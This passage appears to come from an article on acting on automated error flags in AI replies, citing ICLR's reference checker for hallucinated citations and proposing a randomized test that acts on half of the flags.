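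Organisations already act on flags outside chat. According to Kim and colleagues, the machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations. ICLR also reported a significant false alarm rate, which is a good reason to require that flags be confirmed before anyone is penalised.

A developer can directly measure the effect of acting on flags by acting on a random half of them and only logging the rest. People who don't know which half a conversation came from then count the errors in the final replies, including any introduced by acting on a flag. At a precision of 20%, 121 flags contain only 24 real faults, or about 12 in each half, so a reliable comparison would take many thousands of replies. The test should exclude flags about wheelchair access, because ignoring half of them could hurt someone. The developer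 can test how to handle those flags on old conversations instead.
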